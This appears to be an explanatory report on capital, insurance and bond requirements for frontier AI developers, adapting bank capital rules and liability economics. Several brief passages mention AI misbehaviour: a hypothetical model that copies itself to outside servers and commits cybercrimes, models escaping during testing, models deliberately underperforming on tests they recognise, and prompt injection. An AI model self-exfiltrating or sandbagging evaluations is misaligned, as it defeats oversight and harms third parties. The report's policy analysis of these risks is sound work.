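# Capital, insurance and bond requirements for frontier AI developers

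## Why require a developer to show it can pay for harm

A financial responsibility requirement is a legal duty to prove in advance that one can pay for harm one may cause. The proof may be money in reserve, an insurance policy, a bond, or a guarantee from a richer company. Some proposals would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to provide this proof before building such a model.

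Most people know the idea from driving. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance for the harm their cars do to others. The insurers who pay those claims also fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents this arrangement as a pattern for AI. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that similar duties apply to firms that transport hazardous waste, builders and banks.

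In the United States, only a nuclear plant's operator is liable for an accident, regardless of fault and up to a cap, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). The operator must insure against this liability, and the insurers send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. Trout wants much the same for frontier AI developers. Trout has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, and so has a commercial interest in whether developers must insure.

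AI laws have so far relied on safety and disclosure duties, backed by fines, rather than proof that a developer can pay for harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with the EU's AI Act and several voluntary codes. It finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of a model, and act to reduce them. Most also require developers to report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois in similar terms. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, with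 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These fines punish violations of the statute; they do not increase with the damage a model does or compensate those harmed.

None of the three state laws, nor the EU's AI Act, requires a developer to hold capital, buy insurance or post a bond. The most likely exception elsewhere is Kazakhstan. Kupbayeva's *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* reports that parliament accepted a Senate amendment introducing mandatory liability insurance for harm caused by AI systems. The earlier draft had provided only for voluntary cover. The law, which took effect in January 2026 according to EY (2025), covers AI systems in general and does not single out frontier developers.

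*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Lawyers are less sure, since few precedents settle whether the developer or the user is liable for what a model does. Even if courts held the developer liable, the policy would still depend on the developer being able to pay.

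### Liability rules and the people outside the contract

Two rules govern most accidents. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, even if they were careful. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. According to *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would treat frontier AI as one of these activities, but only when an AI model causes catastrophic harm.

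In the simplest economic model both rules produce the right amount of care. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the harm if one happens. The best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)H,

the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A strictly liable firm pays H whenever an accident happens, so it faces exactly this sum and picks the best x for its own sake. Under negligence the court sets the standard at the same x, and the firm meets the standard because doing so frees it from paying at all.

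Some risk remains even when everyone has been careful. Strict liability places that risk on the firm, while negligence leaves it with the victims. A careful firm under negligence therefore has too little reason to ask whether it should carry on an activity at all, or on such a scale. Negligence also fails to cover conduct that courts find hard to judge. Shavell gives the example of research and development, which makes this a large gap for a company that mainly does such work.

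Customers who know that a product is risky can pay less for it or refuse it, which puts some pressure on the seller even without a lawsuit. Third parties, people who are neither the developer nor its customers, cannot do this. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a model that is still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Its victims would not have bought anything from the developer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that developers and users can divide liability between themselves by contract, but nobody can sign a contract with a stranger who does not yet know that a model will harm them.

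### The judgment-proof problem

Liability does its work through the fear of paying, and nobody fears losing money they do not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, starts from a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses $30,000, just as if the harm had been $30,000, and so has no financial reason to guard against the other $70,000. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Firms can be judgment-proof as well: Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. In general, a firm with assets A that faces harm H weighs only the smaller of the two, and the sum it minimises shrinks to

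x + p(x) min(A, H).

Suppose a disaster at a frontier developer would cost third parties $500 billion, and the firm has $50 billion. The chance of disaster is 0.2% a year, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would cut it to 0.1%.

The precaution is well worth its cost to society. Cutting the probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves, on average, $500 million a year (0.001 × $500 billion) for an outlay of $200 million. But the firm has only $50 billion of its own at stake, so it would save only $50 million and declines to take the precaution. It would accept only if it had at least $200 billion at stake, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the fall in probability ($200 million ÷ 0.001).

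As long as the harm is at least $200 billion, its exact size does not affect how much a developer must have at stake for this precaution to be worthwhile. That amount depends only on the precaution's cost and how much it reduces the probability of disaster. A precaution that cost $400 million for the same reduction would require $400 billion at stake.

Shavell also worried that judgment-proof firms enter businesses they should stay out of, and the same figures illustrate this. With the precaution, the activity costs society $700 million a year ($200 million for the precaution and $500 million in expected harm), so it is worth having only if it brings in more than that. The firm skips the precaution and risks only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million and it will go ahead for a gain of $150 million.

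The reasoning so far assumes strict liability. Shavell showed that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard of care avoids liability, while under strict liability taking care only reduces the chance of being liable. If a court would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, the firm can spend $200 million and owe nothing, or skip it and face a 0.2% chance of losing everything. It will take the precaution once it has $100 billion to lose, half the figure under strict liability, but will still skip it if it has only $50 billion.

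The arithmetic includes only damages, but managers may also fear disgrace or prison, and customers can desert a firm after an accident. Precautions also effectively cost a nearly insolvent firm less, because it might have lost the money to victims anyway, though Shavell notes that this matters less as accidents become rarer. Trout, however, lists pressures that push even solvent AI companies towards too little care, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. Trout also cites studies of environmental liability that found the judgment-proof effect in practice. The size of the effect may not carry over from pollution to AI, but the mechanism requires only a firm that can cause more harm than it can pay for.

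A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure. If it doesn't take the precaution, full cover for the $500 billion disaster at a fair price would cost 0.2% of $500 billion, or $1 billion a year. The firm's own expected loss is only $100 million a year, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average return never buys such a policy, and a cautious firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level. The main argument for making insurance compulsory is that the firms whose lack of cover matters most have the least reason to buy it.

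### Paying victims and preventing accidents

A financial responsibility requirement may be meant to compensate victims or to make developers careful. People who favour such rules often want both, but a rule that achieves one aim may not achieve the other.

If the firm above were required to have $200 billion at stake, all of it shareholders' money, it would take the precaution. If the disaster happened anyway, the firm could pay only two-fifths of the $500 billion in harm, leaving victims $300 billion short. The requirement would therefore make the firm take care without ensuring that victims are fully compensated.

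If the firm instead had to carry full insurance of $500 billion, from an insurer that cannot tell whether it has taken the precaution, every victim would be paid in full. But the firm would gain nothing by being careful, because its premium would stay the same and the insurer would bear the loss. This is moral hazard, the weakening of care that follows when someone else bears the loss. Shavell found that a fully insured firm in this situation takes no care, though it would usually take some if it were uninsured. In the nuclear example, a utility with a net worth of $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip extra safety inspections or better staff training, because neither would change its premium. Without the policy, it would at least have its own $200 million to protect.

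Compensating victims is, on its own, a weak reason to require developers to prove they can pay for harm. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that each dollar reaching a victim costs a dollar or more in administration. A public fund, or insurance bought by potential victims, would be cheaper. The economic case for the requirement therefore rests heavily on giving developers a reason to be careful. One can also argue that whoever causes harm should pay for it, but that is a moral view that the economic models neither support nor undermine.

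### Whose money is at risk, and who watches

A developer can use any of four instruments to show that it can pay for harm. They differ in who loses money after a disaster, and so in who has a reason to monitor the developer beforehand.

| Instrument | Whose money is at risk | Who watches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | The developer's shareholders' | The shareholders; a regulator checks that the money is there |
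| Liability insurance | The insurer's, up to the policy limit | The insurer, if it can observe precautions |
| Surety bond | The guarantor's at first, then the developer's, because the guarantor recovers what it has paid | The guarantor, mainly for the developer's ability to repay |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company's | The parent, which can also give orders |

A capital requirement works even if no outsider understands AI or knows which precautions a developer should take. If shareholders stand to lose $200 billion when the developer causes harm, they have a financial reason to make sure it takes those precautions. However, the requirement also shuts out careful firms that lack the capital.

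Insurance spares the developer from finding the whole sum, but it rewards precautions only if the insurer can observe and price them. Suppose the firm keeps its $50 billion at risk and buys a policy that pays the next $150 billion. If the insurer can observe a precaution and price it, adopting it lowers the firm's premium by $150 million a year and its own expected loss by another $50 million. The total saving of $200 million just covers the precaution's cost. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, the premium stays the same and the firm saves only $50 million, as it would without insurance.

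A surety bond protects victims as insurance does, but it works like a loan to the developer. The guarantor pays the victims and then recovers the money from the developer, so the developer still has a reason to be careful for as long as it can repay. If a disaster bankrupts the developer, the guarantor bears the loss. The guarantor therefore examines the developer's finances first and may not examine its laboratories at all.

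Parent guarantees address a narrower problem, in which a wealthy group deliberately places a dangerous project in a subsidiary that is "judgment-proof", meaning it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. According to Shavell, making the parent liable helps to the extent that the parent has its own assets at stake and can control the subsidiary's actions. Many parents meet both conditions. Parent guarantees are not an option for a developer with no parent company.

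### Why insurance needs liability behind it

An expert group advising California's governor on frontier AI suggested in a 2025 draft report that encouraging insurance might lead companies to take account of the harm they impose on society. Weil and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI but in their own names, replied that insurance will probably not do this unless the companies are liable for that harm. A liability policy pays what the policyholder owes, so a company that expects to owe nothing has no reason to buy one.

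Even a company that is required to carry insurance might escape liability, and its premium would then stop reflecting the risk. Weil and Arnold list several ways a company might escape liability: gaps in existing law, new statutory protections, federal law overriding state law, or failure to enforce the law. In the earlier example, the firm had $200 billion at stake, $50 billion of its own and $150 billion of its insurer's. If courts would hold it liable after only one disaster in four, the precaution would save the firm and its insurer a combined $50 million a year, the same amount it saved the firm without insurance. Capital requirements have the same weakness, because shareholders don't lose money over damages that no court will award. A bond may avoid this weakness if it pays a public body when the developer breaches a duty, without a victim first having to win a lawsuit.

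Legislators could also remove liability on purpose. PPC Land reported in 2026 that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from civil liability for certain catastrophes, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Compulsory liability insurance would pay nothing in the cases such a shield covered.

Even a strong liability rule would miss some harms. Weil (2024) would make liability the centrepiece of AI governance, yet concedes in *The limits of liability* that using a model to spread misinformation or interfere with an election is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. An insurer would have no reason to charge for that risk, however large it was.

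## Capital buffers modelled on bank rules

Banks have worked under capital requirements for decades. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and regulators, writes the international standards, and each country applies them through its own rules. Much of this system could be adapted to AI developers. The hard part is setting the amount of capital, because the amount for banks is based on loss records that don't exist for AI.

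### Capital as a source of funds

Bank capital is money that shareholders have put into the bank or profits they have left there. If a bank lends out €100, using €92 from depositors and €8 from shareholders, the €8 is its capital. The bank lends this money out with the deposits rather than keeping it in a vault. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the remaining €95 of loans still covers the €92 owed to depositors. The shareholders bear the whole loss, and their stake falls to €3. If borrowers fail to repay €10, the shareholders lose everything and depositors are €2 short.

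A bank facing a higher capital requirement can therefore still lend its money, but its shareholders must fund a larger share of the loans, so they can absorb a larger loss before anyone else is harmed.

The Basel Committee's *Definition of eligible capital* divides bank capital into three layers. Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Its holders take the first losses, are paid last if the bank fails, and can never insist on a dividend. Additional Tier 1 consists of securities with no repayment date. Those that count as debt must convert into shares or be written down when the bank's CET1 ratio falls to a preset trigger of at least 5.125%. Tier 2 is mainly longer-term debt that absorbs losses once the bank has failed.

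Some assets in a bank's accounts don't count towards its capital. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020) explain in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks must deduct items such as goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another) and intangible assets, because these may not absorb losses when needed.

### Risk weights and minimum ratios

A bank that lends to safe borrowers needs less capital than one that lends to risky ones. Regulators therefore compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which each asset counts for more or less than its face value. A €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50. Some complex securities that a bank cannot assess by any approved method carry a weight of 1,250%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank must fund the whole holding with capital, because 8% of 1,250% is 100%.

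A bank adds up its risk-weighted assets for credit, market and operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimums of 4.5% of that sum for CET1, 6% for all Tier 1 capital and 8% for total capital.

Large banks may estimate some of their risks with their own models, which gives them a reason to produce low estimates. The Committee limits this by setting a floor on total risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of the standard method's figure. In its worked example, a bank's own models produce risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method produces 140. The bank must therefore use the floor of 101.5, which raises its minimum capital from about 6.1 to 8.1.

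### When a bank falls into its buffer

Above the minimums sits a capital conservation buffer, a further 2.5% of risk-weighted assets that the bank must hold as CET1. A bank may use up this buffer when it makes losses. While it does so, the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* restrict what it can pay out:

| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |
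| Above 5.125%, to 5.75% | 80% |
| Above 5.75%, to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 6.375%, to 7% | 40% |
| Above 7% | No restriction |

A bank with a ratio of 5.5% and earnings of €1 billion can therefore pay out at most €200 million in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. It can pay more only if it raises the extra amount from private investors. The restrictions apply only to payouts, so its ordinary business continues. Supervisors can also limit how long a bank stays in the buffer, and they check that it has a plan to rebuild its capital. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Capital Buffer Response Framework Explainer* (2021) sets out a more explicit sequence of three stages, each with tighter limits on payouts and a more demanding plan for restoring capital.

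National authorities can increase the buffer by up to another 2.5% when lending across the economy grows dangerously fast. They give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but reductions take effect immediately.

### The charge for legal and operational losses

Most bank capital covers bad loans and falling markets, which have no close parallel in AI. Operational risk is a closer parallel. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines it as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition covers fines, punitive damages and private settlements. The Committee's list of loss events includes hacking damage, defective products and model errors.

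The charge starts from a "business indicator", which combines a bank's interest, fee and trading income, averaged over three years. It is a measure of size. The bank must hold 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For an indicator of €60 billion, the charge in billions of euros is

0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 29 + 0.18 × 30 = 0.12 + 4.35 + 5.40 = 9.87.

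To combine this with its other risks, the bank multiplies it by 12.5, which gives risk-weighted assets of about €123.4 billion. The 8% minimum on that amount is again €9.87 billion. The conservation buffer adds about €3.1 billion, for a total of just under €13 billion.

A multiplier then adjusts the charge for the bank's past losses. The Committee's formula multiplies the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years by 15. The bank must hold more if the result exceeds the size-based charge of €9.87 billion, and may hold less if it is lower. The two are equal when losses have averaged €658 million a year. A bank with less than five years of good data normally uses the size-based charge alone. Regulators may also ignore loss history for every bank in their country. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Australia leaves it out and Canada includes it.

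If a regulator applied the same bands, in dollars, to revenue, a frontier developer with $60 billion a year would need $9.87 billion in capital. That is about a twentieth of the $200 billion the firm in the earlier example needed to have at stake before a worthwhile precaution made financial sense for it. The formula would require $200 billion only from a company with annual revenue of roughly $1.1 trillion.

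Another problem with using revenue is that a developer that has trained a powerful model but not yet sold it would need almost no capital, even though the model could escape during testing. Research spending would be a better guide to such a firm's size. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed safety-testing rules for developers of models above a compute threshold that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A capital rule could combine revenue and research spending in the same way.

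### The few proposals for AI

Few people have proposed detailed capital rules for frontier developers. Some informal sketches would tie a reserve to revenue. Apart from those, the proposal closest to the Basel bank rules is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), by Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts six banking mechanisms to AI, including risk-weighted buffers, stricter treatment of the largest institutions and plans for an orderly shutdown. Under its buffers, a developer with a risky model would have to do more testing, submit to more audits and accept limits on how it runs the model, but would not have to set aside money for victims.

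*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes another proposal, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, to make developers devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to published safety research. In the group's example, the shares are 70% and 25%, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. This would support safety work before an accident but would not compensate anyone afterwards.

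Trout, who favours compulsory insurance, treats minimum asset requirements as the main alternative and notes that economic theory is divided on which works better. Asset requirements may work better where a firm mainly controls the likelihood of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the amount of damage. A frontier developer has some control over both, since testing a model before release makes an accident less likely and being able to shut it down quickly limits the damage. The theory therefore doesn't clearly favour either instrument.

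### What could replace risk weights

Training compute is the easiest measure to use, because a developer knows roughly how much it will need before it starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites training-compute thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a former US executive order. But compute can be a poor measure of capability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate the whole firm instead of individual models.

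Capital requirements based on measured capabilities would track the danger more closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already test for dangerous abilities and tighten safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. But if a worrying result could cost a developer billions of dollars in extra capital, the developer would have a strong reason not to look for one. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A regulator would therefore need outside testers with deep access to the model.

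Mehta's own measure combines compute with how a developer uses the model:

risk score = C × A × R,

where C is training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the most autonomous or widely used system in the industry. Mehta works through an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has an autonomy of 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, because about 400 researchers use it, though it also feeds code into systems that serve other people. The score is 3.15 × 10²⁵.

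Because the developer in this example has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, Mehta uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This doubles the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and moves the agent into the strictest tier. A developer can lower its score by disclosing more, if the new information shows that autonomy or reach is lower than assumed. Mehta also gives highly capable models a minimum reach, so that even a model confined to a laboratory scores above zero.

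Turning this score into a capital requirement means choosing how much capital to require per point, and the formula gives no basis for choosing $1 billion per 10²⁵ points over $100 billion. At $1 billion, the developer would have to hold $6.4 billion, or about $3.2 billion if full disclosure confirmed the central estimates.

Expert judgement could be used to price risk where loss data cannot. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes asking experts, including developers, to estimate the risk, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Trout would use the estimates to set fees in a government indemnity scheme, but a regulator could also use them to set capital requirements. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests an independent index of developers' safety practices, which could work like a credit rating. Both approaches would make the judgement explicit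 but would not ensure that it is accurate.

Developers would try to lower their scores on any measure without lowering the risk, as banks have done with risk-weighted assets. Mehta borrows three remedies from banking: standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of the developer's own score beside the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

### Assets that could still pay

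When a loan goes bad, a bank absorbs the loss by writing down the loan's value in its accounts, which doesn't require cash that day. A developer that harms outsiders faces a claim for money, so the assets behind its capital must still have value and a willing buyer after the accident.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets: $60 billion in chips and data centres, $30 billion in goodwill and other intangibles, and $10 billion in government bonds. It has borrowed $20 billion against the data centres, so its accounts show $80 billion of shareholders' equity. A bank would have to deduct the intangibles, leaving $50 billion of capital. If the developer's model then causes a disaster, the intangibles become worthless, the chips and data centres sell for half price, and the lenders take their $20 billion first. Victims can collect $20 billion, a quarter of the equity in the accounts.

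A rule for developers would therefore need to be stricter than the bank rule about which assets count. Cash and government bonds should count in full, but chips only at a steep discount, since a disaster that alarmed the whole industry would lower chip prices everywhere. Shares in other AI companies could fall for the same reason. Model weights and brand should not count. The requirement would then be closer to holding money in reserve, which is how many people imagine capital requirements work.

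Developers could also issue bonds that turn into shares once damages exceed a set amount, modelled on banks' Additional Tier 1 bonds. The conversion would bring in no new money after an accident, but it would leave more of the developer's existing assets for victims, because bondholders would no longer compete with them. The bonds would also give professional lenders a reason to watch the developer.

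### What a breach would trigger

Limits on dividends would barely affect a young company that pays none. An effective penalty would restrict something the developer wants, such as a larger training run, more users or more freedom for its models to act alone.

In Mehta's example, experts have spent 1,680 hours trying to break an imaginary agent, but most of them work for the developer, and others had limited access. After discounts for both, 588 hours count towards the required 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely, below the threshold of 0.75. The developer must then restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing code into other systems, freeze its user base and pay for an independent evaluation. A shortfall of capital could trigger the same controls.

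A regulator could apply them in stages, as in New Zealand's rules. A developer with a small shortfall would have to stop share buybacks and produce a plan for restoring its capital. With a larger shortfall, it would also have to stop adding users and permissions, and if its capital fell below the minimum, it could not start a more powerful training run. Existing services would continue unless they were dangerous, because their revenue helps to rebuild the buffer and pay victims. Further development is harder to justify, since a developer has the least to lose from another accident when its buffer is nearly gone.

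The ladder would work best after small accidents or ordinary business losses. A catastrophe could wipe out the whole buffer in a day, before any stage took effect. Timing is also a problem in normal conditions. Mehta notes that AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. A developer given 12 months' notice of a higher requirement might train a new generation of models before the requirement applied.

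### Harm without a loss record

A bank cannot lose more on its loans than it has lent. If it funds 8% or 20% of them with capital, a regulator knows that shareholders can absorb that share of the worst possible loss. The harm an AI developer's models can do to others is not limited by the size of its balance sheet, so a capital ratio that would be generous for a bank might cover most of the damage or almost none.

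The operational-risk charge has a similar problem. It counts what a bank has paid, so it misses damages that nobody claims or that the firm cannot afford. Ten years is also a short period in which to observe rare disasters. The developer in the earlier example had a 0.2% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. Its average loss is $1 billion a year, which the bank formula would multiply by 15 to get $15 billion. But there is a 98% chance that the ten-year record would contain no such disaster, and the multiplier could then lower the developer's requirement just because it had been lucky.

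Bank rules apply a 1,250% weight to risks that nobody can assess. The equivalent for this developer would be to hold capital equal to the entire possible loss, $500 billion. A regulator who wants prevention more than full compensation could aim for the smaller amount that makes the important precautions worthwhile, which is $200 billion in the example. The cost and effect of precautions are hard to estimate, but engineers can study them without waiting for a disaster.

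Mehta accepts that the banking analogy has limits. AI capability has no equivalent of the accounts that auditors use to check a bank's capital. Central banks can lend to a failing bank, but nothing equivalent could recall a harmful AI system that had spread. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers might give "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them useful in banking. Mehta answers that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them.

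### How banks responded to a higher requirement

In October 2011 the European Banking Authority required 61 banks to hold core Tier 1 capital of at least 9% of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012, up from a previous minimum of 5%. In each country it chose the largest banks until they made up at least half of the banking sector. Because countries differ in size, some of the chosen banks were no bigger than banks elsewhere that were not chosen, so researchers could compare the two groups.

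*Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) found that the chosen banks met the target by shrinking their risk-weighted assets, not by adding equity. Their capital ratios rose by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison group's, according to Mosk's (2018) summary, *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, but core capital rose by 19% in both groups. The chosen banks cut their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, by 17 percentage points relative to the others. Companies that depended on these banks grew their investment by 6 percentage points less and their sales by 5 points less.

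In a 2020 study of the same episode, Gropp and colleagues found that the chosen banks' regulatory capital rose by 16.2% on average, but shareholders' equity in their accounts rose by only 6.1%. More than half of the increase in regulatory capital came from smaller deductions for items such as goodwill. The price of insuring against the banks' default didn't fall relative to the comparison group, and by one accounting measure the weaker banks moved closer to insolvency. The effect was larger in countries where supervisors had more discretion to be lenient.

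These studies are weak evidence on whether more equity makes a bank safer, because the chosen banks added little more equity than other banks did. They are better evidence of how companies respond when they must meet a capital ratio on a short deadline, although both cover a single episode, during a European debt crisis. A developer could respond in similar ways, by revaluing its assets or by reducing its measured risk. Reducing risk might be welcome, because a developer that trained a smaller model or gave it less autonomy would be doing what the rule intended, whereas a bank that stops lending to sound businesses does damage. But if the measure counted only compute, the developer could lower its requirement by building an equally dangerous model with less compute.

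Mosk suggests requiring banks to raise a set amount of new capital instead of reaching a ratio, as US regulators did in a 2009 stress test. If a developer had to hold a fixed dollar amount, it would gain nothing by shrinking the measure used to set its requirement, and a strict list of eligible assets would mean it gained less by revaluing them. Governments would still have to enforce the requirement against companies they may regard as national champions. Established capital rules can also weaken. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* reports that rules US regulators have issued or proposed since 2025 would, taken together, reduce the capital that banks must hold.

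### The dispute over the cost of equity

The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that banks should have far more equity. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, gives their range as 20–30% of assets. Bankers object that shareholders expect higher returns than lenders, so replacing debt with equity makes funding more expensive. Admati and Hellwig reply that shareholders expect high returns because highly indebted banks are risky. If a bank has more equity, each euro of equity carries less risk, so shareholders should accept a lower return.

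A bank with €100 of assets that earns €5 a year and pays 3% on its debt illustrates the argument. With €10 of equity, it pays €2.70 in interest and has €2.30 left, a return of 23% to shareholders. With €25 of equity, it pays €2.25 and has €2.75 left, a return of 11%. But a 2% fall in the value of its assets wipes out 20% of the equity in the first case and only 8% in the second. If shareholders accept 11% for the safer investment, funding costs the bank €5 in both cases. If they still insist on 23%, funding costs €8 in the second case.

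Critics think the true cost lies somewhere in between. Interest is usually tax-deductible, unlike dividends, so at a tax rate of 25%, replacing €15 of debt in this example would cost the bank about 11 cents a year. Depositors also accept low interest because they can spend their deposits at any time, a convenience that shares don't offer. When a bank issues new shares, some of the benefit goes to existing lenders, whose loans become safer at the shareholders' expense. Economists call this debt overhang, and Mosk reports evidence of it from 2011, when chosen banks with more subordinated debt were more likely to shrink.

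Admati and Hellwig answer that many of these are costs to the bank but not to society. When a bank saves tax by borrowing, someone else must pay that tax, and a government guarantee that makes bank debt cheap is a subsidy from the public.

The argument about deposits doesn't apply to AI developers, since nobody uses their debt as money. Debt overhang matters only for developers that have borrowed heavily. Developers' main objection would be that money held in government bonds cannot buy chips. By Admati and Hellwig's reasoning, investors should accept a lower return on that part of the company, because government bonds are safe. The remaining costs are tax, the expense of raising the money, and the chance of having to pay victims. For a developer with $200 billion at stake and a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, the expected payment to victims is $200 million a year. Without the requirement,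 other people would bear most of that expected cost.

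## Compulsory liability insurance and the insurer as supervisor

A capital requirement can work even if nobody outside the company understands its models. Supporters of compulsory insurance also want an outsider with money at risk, who has a reason to find out how dangerous a developer is and to make it safer. In the earlier example, insurance rewarded a precaution only if the insurer could observe it and adjust the premium. The case for a mandate therefore depends on what insurers would check and whether they would stand to lose enough to make checking worthwhile.

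### What an insurer can do to a policyholder

Trout lists the tools insurers use to control risk. The most familiar is price. A car insurer charges more after a crash, and the American nuclear insurer adjusts its premiums based on what its engineers find at each plant. An AI insurer could charge a developer less for guarding its model weights well or giving outside testers more time before a release.

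An insurer can also use a deductible, which leaves the first part of any loss with the policyholder. Some scholars object that a deductible is just a gap in the insurance, so it can only restore some of the caution that the policy removed. Trout grants that they have a point, but argues that even small deductibles can change behaviour substantially, because people do not respond to cover in proportion to its size. But a deductible that would worry a start-up may have little effect on a company with $50 billion.

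Many insurers monitor their customers. Some car insurers track driving electronically, and Trout cites an American study in which drivers who agreed to this were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer. An AI insurer would need to see a developer's test results, security logs and incident reports, and probably to question its staff.

An insurer can refuse cover until the policyholder meets its conditions. If the law makes insurance compulsory, a business cannot legally operate without it, so refusal is a much stronger tool than a surcharge. Trout gives the example of requiring AI vendors to protect against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. For a frontier developer, the conditions might include a sealed network for dangerous experiments and a tested way of shutting a model down.

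Insurers may also refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the policy's terms, for example through gross negligence. The threat of refusal encourages developers to be careful, but an actual refusal could leave victims with nothing. A law meant to compensate victims would have to make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

Some insurers finance safety research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall that American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and that they set up a car safety institute nearly a decade before the federal government acted. They expect insurers to do similar work on AI. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout also works.

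Insurers have a reason to reduce risk even though risk brings them customers, because once they have sold a policy at a fixed price, every claim they prevent adds to their profit. Lower risk also lets them cut prices and attract more buyers. But a rival that did not pay for the improvement can then offer the safer customer a cheaper policy. Trout therefore expects an insurer that dominates its market to spend more on prevention than one with many competitors.

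### When supervision outweighs moral hazard

Trout's model starts with an uninsured firm that takes too little care, perhaps because it is racing its rivals, is overconfident or has too few assets to lose. Insurance weakens its care further through moral hazard, and a higher policy limit weakens it more. The insurer's supervision pushes care back up. Trout draws this as a diagram, but it can also be written as a sum. If the firm's initial care is c₀, moral hazard removes m and supervision adds r, the firm ends up with

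c₀ − m + r.

Insurance reduces harm only if r is larger than m. If the firm was already taking the right amount of care, an insurer can at best undo the moral hazard that its own policy created. Insurance can therefore do the most good where firms are most careless to begin with. Trout argues that this is true of rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, who cannot punish the firm by buying elsewhere.

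The model has no numbers, and Trout says it needs more empirical testing. The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion, and a disaster would cost $500 billion. Suppose it buys a policy that pays up to $2 billion, the lowest limit in Trout's preferred mandate. A disaster would still cost the developer everything it has, so the policy barely weakens its reason to prevent one, and m is close to zero.

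The insurer also has little financial reason to prevent the disaster. The precaution in the example costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves the insurer an average of $2 million a year (0.001 × $2 billion). Together, the developer and its insurer have $52 billion at stake instead of $50 billion, so a precaution with the same effect would be worth funding at up to $52 million a year, up from $50 million.

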